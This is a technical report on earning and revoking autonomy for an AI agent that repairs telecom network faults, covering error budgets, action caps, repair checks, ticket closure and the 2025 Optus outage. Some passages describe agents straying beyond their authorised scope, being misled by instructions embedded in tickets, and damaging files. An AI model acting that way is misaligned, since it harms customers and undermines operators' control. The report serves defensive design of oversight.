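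Counting the errors is harder than counting a web service's failed requests, which are usually detected at once. Engineers check only a sample of Tier 1 repairs. If they check 5% of the restarts and the agent gets 20 wrong, they should expect to find one, and they have more than a one in three chance of finding none. The operator therefore needs automatic signs of failure for every restart, such as a second ticket for the same cell within a day. Engineers can then use the sample to test whether those signs are reliable.

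### Burn rate

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines burn rate as how fast a service uses its error budget, relative to its target. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. Suppose the agent gets eight restarts wrong in the first three days of a 30-day month, using 40% of its budget in 10% of the time. Its burn rate is 4, and if that continues, the budget will run out after seven and a half days. The burn rate is also the actual error rate divided by the permitted one. If the agent made about 400 restarts in those three days, it got 2% of them wrong, four times the permitted 0.5%.

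Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour, a burn rate of 14.4. That would be a poor rule for the restarts, because a single wrong restart uses 5% of the budget. Measured over an hour, that is a burn rate of 36, so every error would page an engineer. Google has the same problem with services that receive few requests. The invented operator instead measures over three days, in which the budget allows two errors.

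| Wrong restarts in three days | Burn rate | How long the budget would last | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Up to 1 | The whole month | None |
| 3 or 4 | 1.5 to 2 | 15 to 20 days | An engineer looks for a common cause within a working day; nobody gives the agent more freedom |
| 5 to 7 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 9 to 12 days | Engineers check twice as many restarts and halve the hourly cap |
| 8 or more | 4 or more | 7.5 days at most | Software demotes the class at once and pages the budget's owner |

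The steps allow for chance variation. An agent that is exactly on target would still make three or more errors in about a third of all three-day periods, and five or more in about one in 20. It would make eight or more in only about one in 900, so a count that high almost certainly means something has changed.

If the agent makes 20 errors within 30 days, it uses up the budget, and the class stays demoted until engineers have found and fixed the cause. The operator counts errors over the past 30 days rather than the calendar month, much as Thurgood's policy covers the previous four weeks. With calendar months, an agent that used up its budget on the 28th would have a full one again a few days later.

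Telukunta and colleagues make the agent's autonomy a function of the remaining budget, but they don't specify the function. Autonomy grows while the budget is healthy, shrinks towards human review as the budget runs down, and can't expand once the budget is gone. An operator whose budget resets each calendar month would also need to account for the date, because 60% left on day 3 is alarming, while 10% left on day 29 is fine.

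Demotion should also fit the kind of error. If the agent restarts the right cells but closes tickets too early, demotion to Tier 2 is enough, because an engineer then checks each repair before closure. If it restarts the wrong cells, that check only helps the engineer find the damage sooner, so the class has to go to Tier 3.

Demoting the whole class is expensive. At €35 for each review and wait, reviewing 4,000 restarts a month costs €140,000 but would prevent only €24,000 of losses if the agent has a 2% error rate. Google Cloud (2018) similarly calls a freeze on new releases a last resort. A narrower demotion is often possible. If seven of the eight wrong restarts were on one type of radio unit, the operator can demote restarts of that type and leave the others in Tier 1.

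### Harmless and visible errors

Twenty unnecessary restarts at night are less serious than 20 tickets closed while the cells are still down. An operator can allow for this by counting points instead of errors. The invented operator gives one point to a wrong restart that interrupts service for a few minutes, a tenth of a point to an unnecessary restart that affects nobody, and five points to a false closure that leaves a cell down for hours. The budget is then 20 points. If the eight errors were six harmless restarts, one short interruption and one false closure, they would add up to 6.6 points, and the response would be closer supervision. Eight false closures would add up to 40 points, twice the month's budget.

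But an error may have been harmless only by luck. An agent that restarts a working cell at three in the morning, when no one is using it, has made the same misjudgement as one that does so at six in the evening. The operator therefore uses points to decide how strongly to respond, and the unweighted count of errors to decide on promotion. Telukunta and colleagues also count breaches of scope and policy against the budget. In a NOC this would include an attempt to restart a forbidden target, even if the agent's account permissions blocked it.

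Some errors are too serious for any budget to allow. Google gives the example of a contacts application that shows one user's private contacts to another, an error that could justify taking the whole service down. The invented operator demotes a class immediately if a wrong repair stops an emergency call, even if the agent has made no other error all year.

### One mistake at 500 sites

An error count can't stop an agent that repeats a mistake quickly. A wrong restart usually shows up only later, when traffic fails to return or customers complain. If this takes an hour and the agent restarts 500 working cells in that hour, the count is still zero when the last restart runs. Then it jumps to 500, which is 25 months' allowance. The ticket system may even group all 500 into one incident, so that only one error counts against the budget.

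Google describes the same problem with services that aim for 99.999% availability. A complete outage uses up their monthly budget in 26 seconds, before most alerts could reach anyone. The remedy is to make a complete outage unlikely. If a faulty change goes to only 1% of users at first, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

The count also doesn't show where or when errors happen. Twenty wrong restarts in one town at the same moment may leave the town without service, whereas twenty spread across a country over a month are a nuisance.

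So the budget needs both action caps and an error allowance, and both depend on the tier. Operators don't seem to publish such caps, and all the figures below are invented.

| | Tier 1: restart a stalled cell | Tier 2: move traffic off a link | Tier 3: change core routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error target | 99.5% | 99.8% | No unreviewed repairs |
| Errors allowed | 20 a month | 5 a quarter | None |
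| Hourly cap | 20 | 4 | Set by approvals |
| Simultaneous repairs | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Geographic spread | No neighbouring cells at once; 5 an hour in one district | 1 in a region | One router, with its standby untouched |
| During a change freeze | Continues | Engineer approves each move | Emergency repairs only |

The agent makes 5 or 6 restarts in an ordinary hour, so a cap of 20 rarely interferes. The cap limits the mistake that would have hit 500 cells to 20, and the district limit keeps those cells from being clustered together. A real drawback is that the cap also stops the agent during a storm that stalls hundreds of cells, when engineers are busiest, though stalls on that scale shouldn't count as separate Tier 1 incidents.

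A change freeze is a period, such as an election, when the operator bans non-urgent changes. Restarts can continue during a freeze because the cells are already down, but traffic moves need approval because they put working service at risk. The Tier 2 error allowance covers three months because a 99.8% success target on 900 moves a month would allow fewer than two errors a month, too few to measure a rate.

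The caps have to cover all agents together. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents read the entry and lock accounts across the company, while the dashboards show each agent working normally. Separate limits for separate groups of agents would confine the damage to one group. Telukunta and colleagues found no safeguards against this kind of spread in 35 publicly described deployments, though companies may have safeguards they don't disclose.

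A cap per target is also useful, because an hourly cap of 20 would still let an agent restart one broken cell every ten minutes all night. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run cloud software, includes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or after a change that doesn't improve the signal that triggered it.

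### How long a clean record has to be

A class can move to a tier with more autonomy when its record shows that errors are rare. Suppose each repair has a probability p of being wrong. The chance of n correct repairs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**. This is the rule of three, the approximation used earlier. An agent needs 3/0.005 = 600 clean repairs to show that its error rate is under 0.5%.

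| Class | Repairs a month | Time for 600 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a stalled cell | 4,000 | 4.5 days |
| Move traffic off an unstable backhaul link | 900 | 20 days |
| Restart one core software instance | 600 | 1 month |
| Change routing policy on a core router | 25 | 24 months |
| Emergency-call routing fault | 2 | 25 years |

Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the target, has only about a 55% chance of completing 600 repairs without an error. An agent that makes one error doesn't have to start again. The bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the agent needs roughly 950 repairs in total, which adds less than three days for cell restarts.

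The operator has to count every repair since the record began. If it instead waits for any 600 correct repairs in a row, it will eventually get them by luck. An agent that is wrong exactly 0.5% of the time produces such a run after about 3,850 repairs on average, which is less than a month's work.

The formula also assumes that the repairs are independent and that the future resembles the period tested. Restarts collected over four and a half days share the same software version and much the same weather, and may not include a weekend. The invented operator therefore also requires a full month of data, however quickly the count grows.

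During this period an engineer must judge each repair, either before it runs (Tier 3) or before closure (Tier 2). A proposal the engineer rejects counts as an error even though no customer noticed. Otherwise the agent's record would leave out the mistakes that the engineer caught.

### Promoting rare classes

Waiting 24 months to promote core routing changes isn't realistic, so an operator would need other evidence. Google's advice on low-traffic services suggests several options.

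One option is to combine related classes. The operator could count routing changes on smaller and core routers together, which would produce 600 cases much sooner. But Google warns that group figures can hide the complete failure of one member. Success on small routers is also no evidence of how much damage a core change could do, as the Rogers outage showed.

An operator can also test the agent on artificial cases, by replaying old incidents or causing faults in a simulated copy of the network. It could run 600 of these in a week. These tests can show that the agent often fails, but they are weaker evidence that it works, because a simulation probably has the same gaps as the operator's inventory.

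The most promising option is to make each error less harmful. In the cost calculation for the router, the agent could act alone with a 2% error rate if a mistake cost less than about €71,000, instead of the assumed €2 million. The operator might achieve this by limiting the agent to one router at a time and automatically restoring the old policy within a minute if traffic falls. If so, the agent would have to demonstrate an error rate under 2%, which takes 150 changes without an error, or six months. The operator would also have to test the automatic restoration at least as carefully as it tests the agent, including when the management connection is down.

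Even so, the operator's own limits would keep the change in Tier 3 because of the number of customers who depend on the router. Only a narrower class of changes could leave Tier 3, such as changes to a policy that affects a single small customer network. Keeping the rest there is reasonable, since reviewing all 25 changes costs only €26,500 a month.

### When the model changes

An agent's old record becomes unreliable with a new model, just as it does with new equipment, because the agent may choose a different repair from the same evidence. Bhati lists as an open research question whether reliability evidence remains valid after such changes, and considers versioned records and replayable runs necessary for answering it.

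The safest rule is to reset the agent's record to zero after each model update. For cell restarts this causes little delay, because the agent can repeat its 600 repairs in under a week and complete the required month soon after. For core routing it rules out promotion based on the record, because the model is unlikely to stay in use for the required 24 months.

Before trying a new model version, the invented operator replays the last 600 incidents with it and compares its commands with the old model's. If all of them match, the old results are still relevant. Where they differ, nobody knows how the new command would have turned out, and these are the cases that matter. The operator therefore uses the replay only to decide whether to try the new version, not to justify a partial reset. If it goes ahead, it moves its restarts to Tier 2 until the new version has its own record. It also starts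 with one region, so that a fault in the new version can't appear everywhere at once.

Smaller changes also need a rule, because a new sentence in the agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues recommend releasing code, prompts and policies as one versioned unit that the company can roll back together. This at least shows which version produced which track record. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should forbid unannounced updates, or the operator may not know that its evidence no longer applies.

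### Published rules for promotion and demotion

The principle that agents should earn their autonomy has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements based on demonstrated performance, instead of fixing the level of autonomy once. More detailed rules exist, but none comes from telecoms.

Under *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for office and software teams that work with AI, an agent can move up a tier after at least three work cycles at the lowest tier, five at the next and eight at the one after that, if its error rate is below the tier's limit and it has made no critical errors. (HAIF numbers its tiers in the opposite direction, so its Tier 4 has the most autonomy.) The agent moves down after just one critical error, after two cycles in a row above the limit, or when the team no longer has time to check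 its work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without approval.

Giving every engineer on shift that power suits a NOC, because the first person to notice a pattern may be a junior employee working at night. The cycle counts are a poorer fit because they don't account for how many actions each cycle contains. At two weeks per cycle, as in Bara's example, eight cycles would contain nearly 15,000 cell restarts but only about 93 core routing changes. Even if all 93 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.2%.

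Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, adjust an agent's autonomy using the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. They divide the agent's work on each skill into blocks of equal size. The agent is promoted only if its correction rate is below a fixed maximum and lower than it was three blocks earlier, and a person authorises the promotion. It is demoted automatically if the rate rises too far or it meets cases too different from those it knows.

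Counting blocks of outputs solves the volume problem, but under a literal reading of the requirement to improve, an agent that has needed no corrections since the start would never qualify, because it can't improve on zero. A fixed maximum for corrections, combined with the rule of three, would be simpler and fairer.

Weber and Taneja also note that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend seeded checks, in which the operator slips known errors into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. At the invented operator, adding ten deliberately wrong proposals a month to the approval queue would be enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything.

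None of these promotion rules has been field-tested. Bara calls the thresholds reasoned estimates and illustrates them with an invented team. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which another language model graded written advice. Scores fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 after the system switched its method. The pilot supports their way of detecting and correcting a decline, but it didn't involve promoting an agent. The three studies by Telukunta and colleagues cover past failures, available tools and company practice, but none tests whether an error budget makes agents safer.

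Demotion has somewhat better support, since Microsoft's Azure cloud already demotes agents automatically. It also needs less proof, because a mistaken demotion wastes some engineering time, whereas a mistaken promotion can cause an outage. It therefore makes sense that both frameworks promote agents slowly and demote them quickly.

### Who owns the budget

The team that builds the agent shouldn't own its autonomy budget. Managers usually judge that team by how many tickets the agent closes, so the team gains from every promotion, while the NOC and the customers deal with the agent's errors. Bara requires a named person to answer for everything an AI system produces, on the grounds that when responsibility lies with a process, nobody has enough reason to keep checking. The head of network operations is a natural choice to own the budget. The automation team can apply for a promotion, the owner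 decides, and any engineer on shift can demote. Thurgood's policy sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer, who should be senior enough to overrule either side.

The owner also needs to know how people can make the figures look better than the network's actual performance. The easiest way is to reclassify failures. Suppose the agent gets 24 restarts wrong in a month, and someone relabels five of them as hardware faults. The count drops to 19, and the class keeps its autonomy. This can happen without dishonesty, because the cause of a failed restart is often unclear and the agent may fill in the closure code.

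Thurgood's policy covers miscategorised errors. A team still has to work on reliability if it would have missed its target had those errors been counted against the budget. It doesn't have to stop other work if the errors that used up the budget didn't affect any user. A NOC could apply this by counting any repeat fault on a restarted cell within 24 hours as the agent's error, unless an engineer outside the automation team decides otherwise. That engineer may also be biased, especially if the agent threatens jobs in the NOC, so the owner should review a few of these decisions each month.

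Other methods don't require anyone to change a label. Because the budget is a share of N, an agent earns five more permitted errors by restarting another 1,000 cells that would have recovered by themselves. The operator can prevent this by fixing the budget in advance from the expected number of faults. A team can also split a class in two after a bad month and present the better half as a new class with a clean record. Sometimes a split is justified, as with the faulty type of radio unit, but the errors must then stay in the record of the half that produced them.

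The owner can also lower the count by having engineers check fewer repairs. Errors that leave no automatic trace then go uncounted, and the agent seems to improve. HAIF suggests starting with a sample of 20% and reducing it as the error rate settles. This is sensible as long as someone other than the budget's owner approves each reduction.

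## Carrying out a repair and closing the ticket without review

An operator can count only the agent errors it detects, so an unreviewed repair needs checks before, during and after the command. The invented operator's agent takes ten steps to restart a stalled cell at 2 a.m., and at most of these steps it may have to stop and hand the incident to an engineer.

Part of this sequence predates language models. ETSI's *Self-healing concepts and requirements* (2017, reissued 2024) describes a loop for automatic repair. Software detects a trigger such as an alarm, gathers more data, diagnoses the fault, backs up the configuration, runs a recovery action and evaluates the result. If the fault persists, the software tries again until it reaches a limit on attempts or time. It then restores the earlier state if necessary, reports the result and logs what it did.

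ETSI requires the backup, the return and the log only when needed. That is reasonable for a script, because engineers can read its steps in advance, but all three should be compulsory for an agent. ETSI's general procedure also has no step for reserving the device, rehearsing the repair or checking whether the fault recurs.

### Before the restart

The software that controls the repair first rechecks the fault, because several minutes may have passed since the diagnosis. It reads the traffic counter and the number of connected phones directly from the radio unit, without relying on the agent's summary. A cell with no traffic at two in the morning may be idle, so a test device also tries to connect. If the device connects, the cell has recovered or was never broken, so the software cancels the restart and passes the ticket to an engineer. It does the same if the readings contradict each other.

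Next, the software checks the change calendar, other agents' tasks and technician sign-ins for any other work at the mast. If it finds any, it ends the automatic repair, even if the work seems unrelated. A technician may have switched the cell off to work safely near the antenna, and a restart could turn the transmitter back on.

The agent then requests a lock, which reserves the radio unit so that no other agent or script can change it. If another task already holds the lock, the agent hands over at once, because its evidence would go out of date while it waited. If the agent gets the lock, the software repeats the first two checks in case something changed just before the lock took effect. The lock needs an expiry time, or a crashed agent could keep others from repairing a broken cell. It also works only with tools that check for it, and an engineer who logs in to the unit directly may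 not know it exists.

The fourth step is to save the unit's configuration, software version and fault logs. The logs matter because a restart usually erases the state of the hung process, which third-line support needs to find out why it hangs. If the software can't save this information or read the saved copy back, the agent stops.

If the operator has a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network), a rehearsal on it comes last. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* describes agents that use twins to test and rank plans before anyone changes the live network. A twin is only moderately useful for a cell restart. It can show whether the command is valid for this software version and which cells it would interrupt, but not whether the restart will fix the hung process, because the twin probably doesn't contain the defect.

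A rehearsal is much more useful for moving traffic from link A to link B, because the twin could show the 120% load at 20:00 before it affected any customer, provided the inventory it relies on is correct. The agent should hand over if the rehearsal predicts harm to a working service, or if the twin no longer matches the live network. Without a twin, the software can at least check the command's format and target.

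### The restart and the hours after it

The agent now restarts one process on one cell. It starts with the mildest action that could work, since resetting the whole radio unit might interrupt other cells. The software compares the target in the command with the cell in the ticket and blocks the command if they differ. TM Forum, in an article on a project to build trust in Level 4 networks, lists incorrect API execution among the errors that can directly affect service. (An API is the interface through which one program sends commands to another.)

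When a restart command gets no reply, the restart may have failed, or it may have worked and only the reply was lost. In the second case, another restart could interrupt a cell that is just recovering. Malik has each tool declare whether repeating its action gives the same result, which identifies the commands the software can safely retry. A restart isn't one of them, so the agent has to read the cell's state before trying again. If it can't reach the cell, it hands over.

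A separate agent or program should verify the repair, because the agent that made the diagnosis would probably interpret the new readings in light of that diagnosis. The verifier checks that the process is running, that a test device can make a call and use data, and that neighbouring cells still work. The invented operator allows five minutes for these checks. ETSI's loop permits repeated attempts, but the operator allows only one, because a failed restart is evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. If the restart fails, an engineer takes over.

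If the checks succeed, the agent releases the lock and watches for a relapse. Malik calls this the "bake-in period" and lets the operator set its length. In the invented operator's old tickets, 90% of the cells that stalled again did so within four hours, so the agent watches for at least that long. Some faults appear only under load, so it watches a cell restarted at 2 a.m. until 9 a.m. to include the morning traffic. If the cell stalls again in that time, the agent hands over instead of trying a second restart. If somebody changes anything else on the mast, the watch starts again.

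The ninth step is to roll back the repair or close the ticket. A restart is hard to roll back because no command reverses it. If the unit comes back with different settings, the software can restore the saved ones. If it doesn't come back at all, someone has to drive to the mast. After a failed rollback, the agent makes no further changes and pages an engineer, because each new attempt would take the unit further from a known state. The Australian operator nbn already uses automatic rollback, but Bilal and colleagues found no independent assessment of automatic rollback in any system they reviewed.

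The last step is to complete the record, which the control software has been writing throughout. It contains the readings, the result of every check, the exact command and the versions of the model and its instructions. Malik's system adds a plain-language explanation, which saves engineers time but shouldn't count as evidence, because a model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong repair. The agent shouldn't start if the log isn't working.

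### Why the limits have to be outside the model

These stops are reliable only if the agent cannot skip them. At the invented operator, the agent has no password for the radio unit, so it asks a separate control service, which holds the credentials, to restart a particular cell. The service checks the tier, the target, the lock and the caps in the autonomy budget, then runs the command or refuses it.

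Malik's authorisation engine has similar layers. Each agent has its own identity and is limited to a set of devices. The engine sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive, and limits how often an agent can act and how many devices it can affect at once. NVIDIA describes a further layer, a runtime called OpenShell that isolates each agent and restricts the files, network connections and tools it can use.

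Limits written into the agent's prompt would be weaker. An agent that followed a rule 99.9% of the time would still break it about four times in 4,000 restarts, and nobody could predict which four. In 2026, AI developers found that some of their leading models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope. An agent also can't enforce a shared cap, because it has no count of the cells that other agents have restarted in the past hour.

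Logs and tickets can also contain misleading instructions, whether or not an attacker planted them. For example, an old ticket may tell staff to always reset both radio units on a mast, which was good advice for equipment that the operator has since replaced. The model receives this note along with the operator's own instructions, and no filter can reliably separate the two. The control service does not receive the note, and it would refuse the second reset because the second unit is still serving customers.

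A misled agent can still do harm within its permissions. It could restart the wrong cell if the readings are also misleading, or try to close a ticket too early. The control service can also have bad rules, but unlike a prompt, they are static and engineers can test them. The agent's account must not be able to change those rules, its own permissions or the log.

### Microsoft's Azure deployment

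Malik reports that a system with most of these steps is running in a production cloud network. Malik identifies the operator only as "a major cloud provider", but works for Microsoft's Azure Networking.

Four agents share the work. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds its topology and history, and determines whether the system may handle it alone. The planning agent chooses the most likely cause and writes a plan with success criteria and conditions for aborting. The execution agent takes the locks, records the earlier state and makes the changes one after another. The verification agent runs health checks, monitors for recurrence of the fault and starts a rollback if the checks fail. If any agent doesn't respond in time, the incident goes to a person.

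The planning agent works from playbooks. The system derives these from the commands and decisions of engineers resolving earlier incidents, then tests them on historical data. Before each change, the system runs the blast-radius check described earlier. It also runs fixed checks on every plan that a language model writes. For critical decisions, several separate runs of a model have to agree.

Demotion is automatic. If repairs in one class fail too often within a set time, the agent loses autonomy for that class. If failures rise across all classes, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Repeated overrides by engineers trigger a review. Malik also describes a highest level of autonomy, at which the agent may refine its own procedures. That level has no counterpart among the four tiers, and each refinement would cast the same doubt on the agent's record as a model update does.

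Malik reports that the system resolved over 90% of incidents in well-understood classes without human help and cut resolution time from hours to minutes. It carried out unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, and none of these had an effect customers could see. A small percentage of repairs led to an automatic rollback, and every rollback finished within its time limit.

These results are encouraging, but outsiders can't check them. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, list the classes or say how many were well understood. Even a perfect result is hard to interpret without counts. By the rule of three, if 300 unnecessary repairs caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. If 30,000 caused none, that upper limit would fall to 0.01%.

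The results also may not carry over to telecom. A cloud provider can often take a router out of service because others share its load, but a rural mast may be the only one for miles. At the invented operator, a 5% rate of unnecessary repairs would mean 200 needless restarts a month, ten times its allowance of 20 errors. Malik doesn't report how many resolved incidents came back, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how many tickets the system was right to close.

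### Closing is a separate decision

An agent can carry out a repair correctly and still not have good reason to close the ticket. A restart can clear the alarms without fixing the fault, as in ITBench. The silent cell may never have raised an alarm, in which case an agent that waited only for alarms to clear could have closed the ticket immediately.

On 18 September 2025, Australia's Optus network looked healthy while most emergency calls on it failed for about 14 hours across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Human work caused the failure, and no AI agent was involved.

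Nokia, a contractor to Optus, was upgrading firewalls. At 12:17 a.m., its engineers closed a gateway in South Australia to new calls without first diverting the traffic, according to Optus's timeline in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then registered on other gateways. But each emergency call needed a new registration, and many phones never found another route.

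AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. Of the rest, 84 took another path through Optus and 66 switched to a competitor's network, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecom society that republished coverage of the independent review. Information Age links the outage to four deaths, but Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* links it to two.

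Most of the usual indicators looked fine. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said normal calls were connecting and national call volumes had raised no concern. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failure in some states. Telstra, which operates the emergency-call platform, did not notice the failure either. Telstra explains in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* that 66 extra calls over 14 hours were too few to stand out.

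Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Rue also said at first that there had been no alarms, but later told the Australian Senate that there had been alarms and staff had not acted on them. Nokia had dismissed an early alert as a side effect of the planned work. Optus had opened a ticket and asked Nokia about the alert, but no investigation followed. Checks after the change showed call failures rising, but staff missed this. Five customers then reported that they couldn't reach emergency services, and the call centre escalated none of their reports.

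### What an agent would have done at Optus

Kerry Schott, who led the review for Optus's board, counted at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review, objects that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure three colleagues had reviewed. It argues that the review never explains why the choices seemed reasonable at the time. This objection matters for automation because an agent that always followed approved procedures would have closed the same gateway.

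Risk tiers might not have prevented it. Nokia had rated the change "no impact", and the inventory listed the firewall as low risk, so an agent that took its risk factors from those entries would have had too much autonomy. The upgrade also differed from the six earlier ones on this type of firewall, because an engineer had added a step, as a precaution, that took equipment out of service. As at Rogers, the earlier successes involved a different action and did not show that this one was safe.

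Nokia found no failed calls in the gateway's data because the calls had never reached the part of the network that normally produces the records. Optus first thought the outage had affected 10 calls, then 100, then more than 600, before settling on 455. An agent that must search for failed emergency calls before closing a ticket should therefore start with the call attempts that the radio cells record, since an empty list from the core could mean that no call reached it.

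The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two duties on emergency calls. That figure counts alleged breaches, not callers. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026) reports that it had already ordered Optus to explain how it tests for outages before it changes its systems.

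Optus now makes about 2,000 emergency test calls a day at regional level (TelSoc, 2026), or one every 43 seconds if they are evenly spaced. These calls test the service itself, but one successful call isn't enough to confirm a repair. About a quarter of emergency callers got through during the outage, so a single test call might have connected too. If the results were independent, three test calls would all have connected less than 2% of the time.

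Test calls wouldn't be fully independent if they all came from the same phone model. Laboratory tests for the review found that Apple and Samsung phones tried different ways of reaching another network. Even calls that succeeded often took 40 to 60 seconds. A test should therefore use several models and set a time limit. Operators also need to agree on a test route with the emergency services, so that test calls don't occupy the people who answer real ones.

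### Closing criteria for the stalled cell

The invented operator closes a ticket only if every row of this table is satisfied.

| Criterion | Evidence | The ticket stays open if |
|---|---|---|
| Phones can use the cell | Test voice call and data session | Either fails |
| Emergency calls connect | Three test calls from different phone models | Any fails or takes over 15 seconds |
| Customers have returned | Traffic in the morning busy hour, compared with the last four weeks | It is under half the usual level |
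| Neighbouring cells are normal | Their load and failed calls | Either is still unusually high |
| Nobody still reports the fault | Complaints and tickets from the area | Any describes the same problem |
| Equipment reports no fault | Alarm list | Any related alarm remains |

Alarms are only one of six criteria. The most useful is probably the return of customers to the cell, because it covers faults that nobody thought to test for. It also takes the longest to confirm, so the cell is back in service at about 02:15 but its ticket stays open until after 09:00. Because this makes the ticket closure statistics look worse, the operator records restoration and closure times separately, so that nobody has a reason to shorten the monitoring period.

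The software can close a ticket before anyone has found the cause. If the same cell needs a third restart within a month, it closes the incident as usual but opens a separate ticket for the third line to investigate why the process keeps hanging.

### Measuring false closure

Some false closures will still get through. An operator can look for them in reopened tickets, repeat faults on the same equipment, customer complaints and a random audit of closed tickets, each of which finds different errors. If staff open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one, for example, the reopening rate stays low however often the agent is wrong. Complaints arrive slowly, and the Optus case shows that even accurate ones are useless if nobody passes them on.

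The invented operator audited one month in which the agent closed 4,000 stalled-cell tickets and automatic signs flagged 60 of them. Engineers checked all 60, then drew 200 at random from the other 3,940. They looked at each cell's traffic for the day after the ticket was closed before reading the agent's closing note, so that the note wouldn't influence them.

| How the operator selected the ticket | Tickets checked | False closures found |
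|---|---|---|
| Someone reopened it | 8 | 1 |
| The cell failed again within 24 hours | 12 | 2 |
| A customer in the area complained | 40 | 0 |
| Random sample of the rest | 200 | 1 |

The agent made three false closures among the flagged tickets. A random sample of 200 contained one error, a rate of 0.5%, which suggests about 20 more among the 3,940 unflagged tickets. The automatic signs therefore seem to have caught only three of about 23 false closures.

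The estimate is rough. Engineers have confirmed only one unflagged false closure, but at 95% confidence the total could be as high as about 90. Even if the sample had contained no errors, that upper limit would have been nearly 60. Combining samples from several months would narrow the range, provided the agent and the equipment stayed the same.

The sampled error is more useful than the estimate because it shows engineers what to fix and what to search for. The restarted cell carried data but no voice calls, and the test call before closure had used an internet calling app by mistake. Engineers can correct the test and search all 4,000 closed tickets for cells that carried data but no voice calls on the day after closure. If they find 14 more, the agent has 18 known false closures. That is still under its limit of 20 errors, but at five points each the closures total 90 points against a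 budget of 20. The class then moves to Tier 2 until the corrected test has its own record.

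## Handing an incident to an engineer as a prepared recommendation

When a repair belongs to Tier 3 or fails an automatic check, the agent stops and an engineer decides. That engineer may be seeing the incident for the first time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of autonomy for agents in banks. For agents that work alone until they need help, it identifies the handoff as the source of risk. A prepared recommendation should therefore give the engineer enough information to reject the agent's proposal, not just to approve it.

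### A recommendation for a core routing change

In this invented example, the operator's core router CR-2 reaches the northern region over two links, North-1 and North-2, which can each carry 100 Gbit/s. The router uses the route with the highest preference number and splits traffic evenly between routes that tie for highest. At 14:10 the agent sends an engineer this recommendation.

| Item | Content |
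|---|---|
| Fault | All traffic for the region uses North-2, which is at 78 Gbit/s. North-1 carries nothing. Customers still have normal service. |
| Evidence | At 01:32 an engineer lowered the preference of North-1 from 100 to 80 before replacing a card. The work ended at 04:00, but the value is still 80. North-2 is at 100. |
| Rival explanations | North-1 is faulty: unlikely, since test traffic crosses it without loss. The engineer left the value at 80 on purpose: possible, since the change ticket has no closing note. |
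| Exact commands, on CR-2 only | `set policy-options policy-statement FROM-NORTH-1 term customers then local-preference 100`, then `commit confirmed 5`, then `commit` if the checks pass |
| Expected effect | Each link carries about 39 Gbit/s within two minutes. |
| Blast radius | 400,000 customers, including their emergency calls |
| Rollback plan | CR-2 restores the old value by itself after five minutes unless the control service confirms the change. This works without a management connection. |
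| Confidence | 90% that the repair is right. Of 20 earlier core routing proposals at this level, 18 were right. |
| Not checked | Whether the new card can carry full traffic; whether the engineer meant to leave the value at 80 |
| Decision needed by | 17:15. Traffic will probably exceed the capacity of North-2 at about 17:30. |

The row listing what the agent did not check is probably the most useful one here. The repair is right only if nobody meant the value to stay at 80, and one phone call can settle that. Without the row, the engineer might assume the agent had already checked this. Listing rival explanations helps for a similar reason, since Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to pursue the first plausible cause.

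The engineer needs to see the effect of the commands as well as their text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). The routing example has the same problem, because `commit confirmed 5` activates every pending change on the router, which may include a colleague's unfinished work. The control service should therefore show the full difference between the current configuration and the new one.

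Earlier steps can also turn a harmless-looking action into a wrong one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoices several steps earlier. They solve this by stating the combined effect in one sentence above the approval button and linking it to the supporting events. Separate software records those events, so the sentence doesn't depend on the agent's account. For the same reason, the blast radius and the configuration difference in a NOC should come from the control service.

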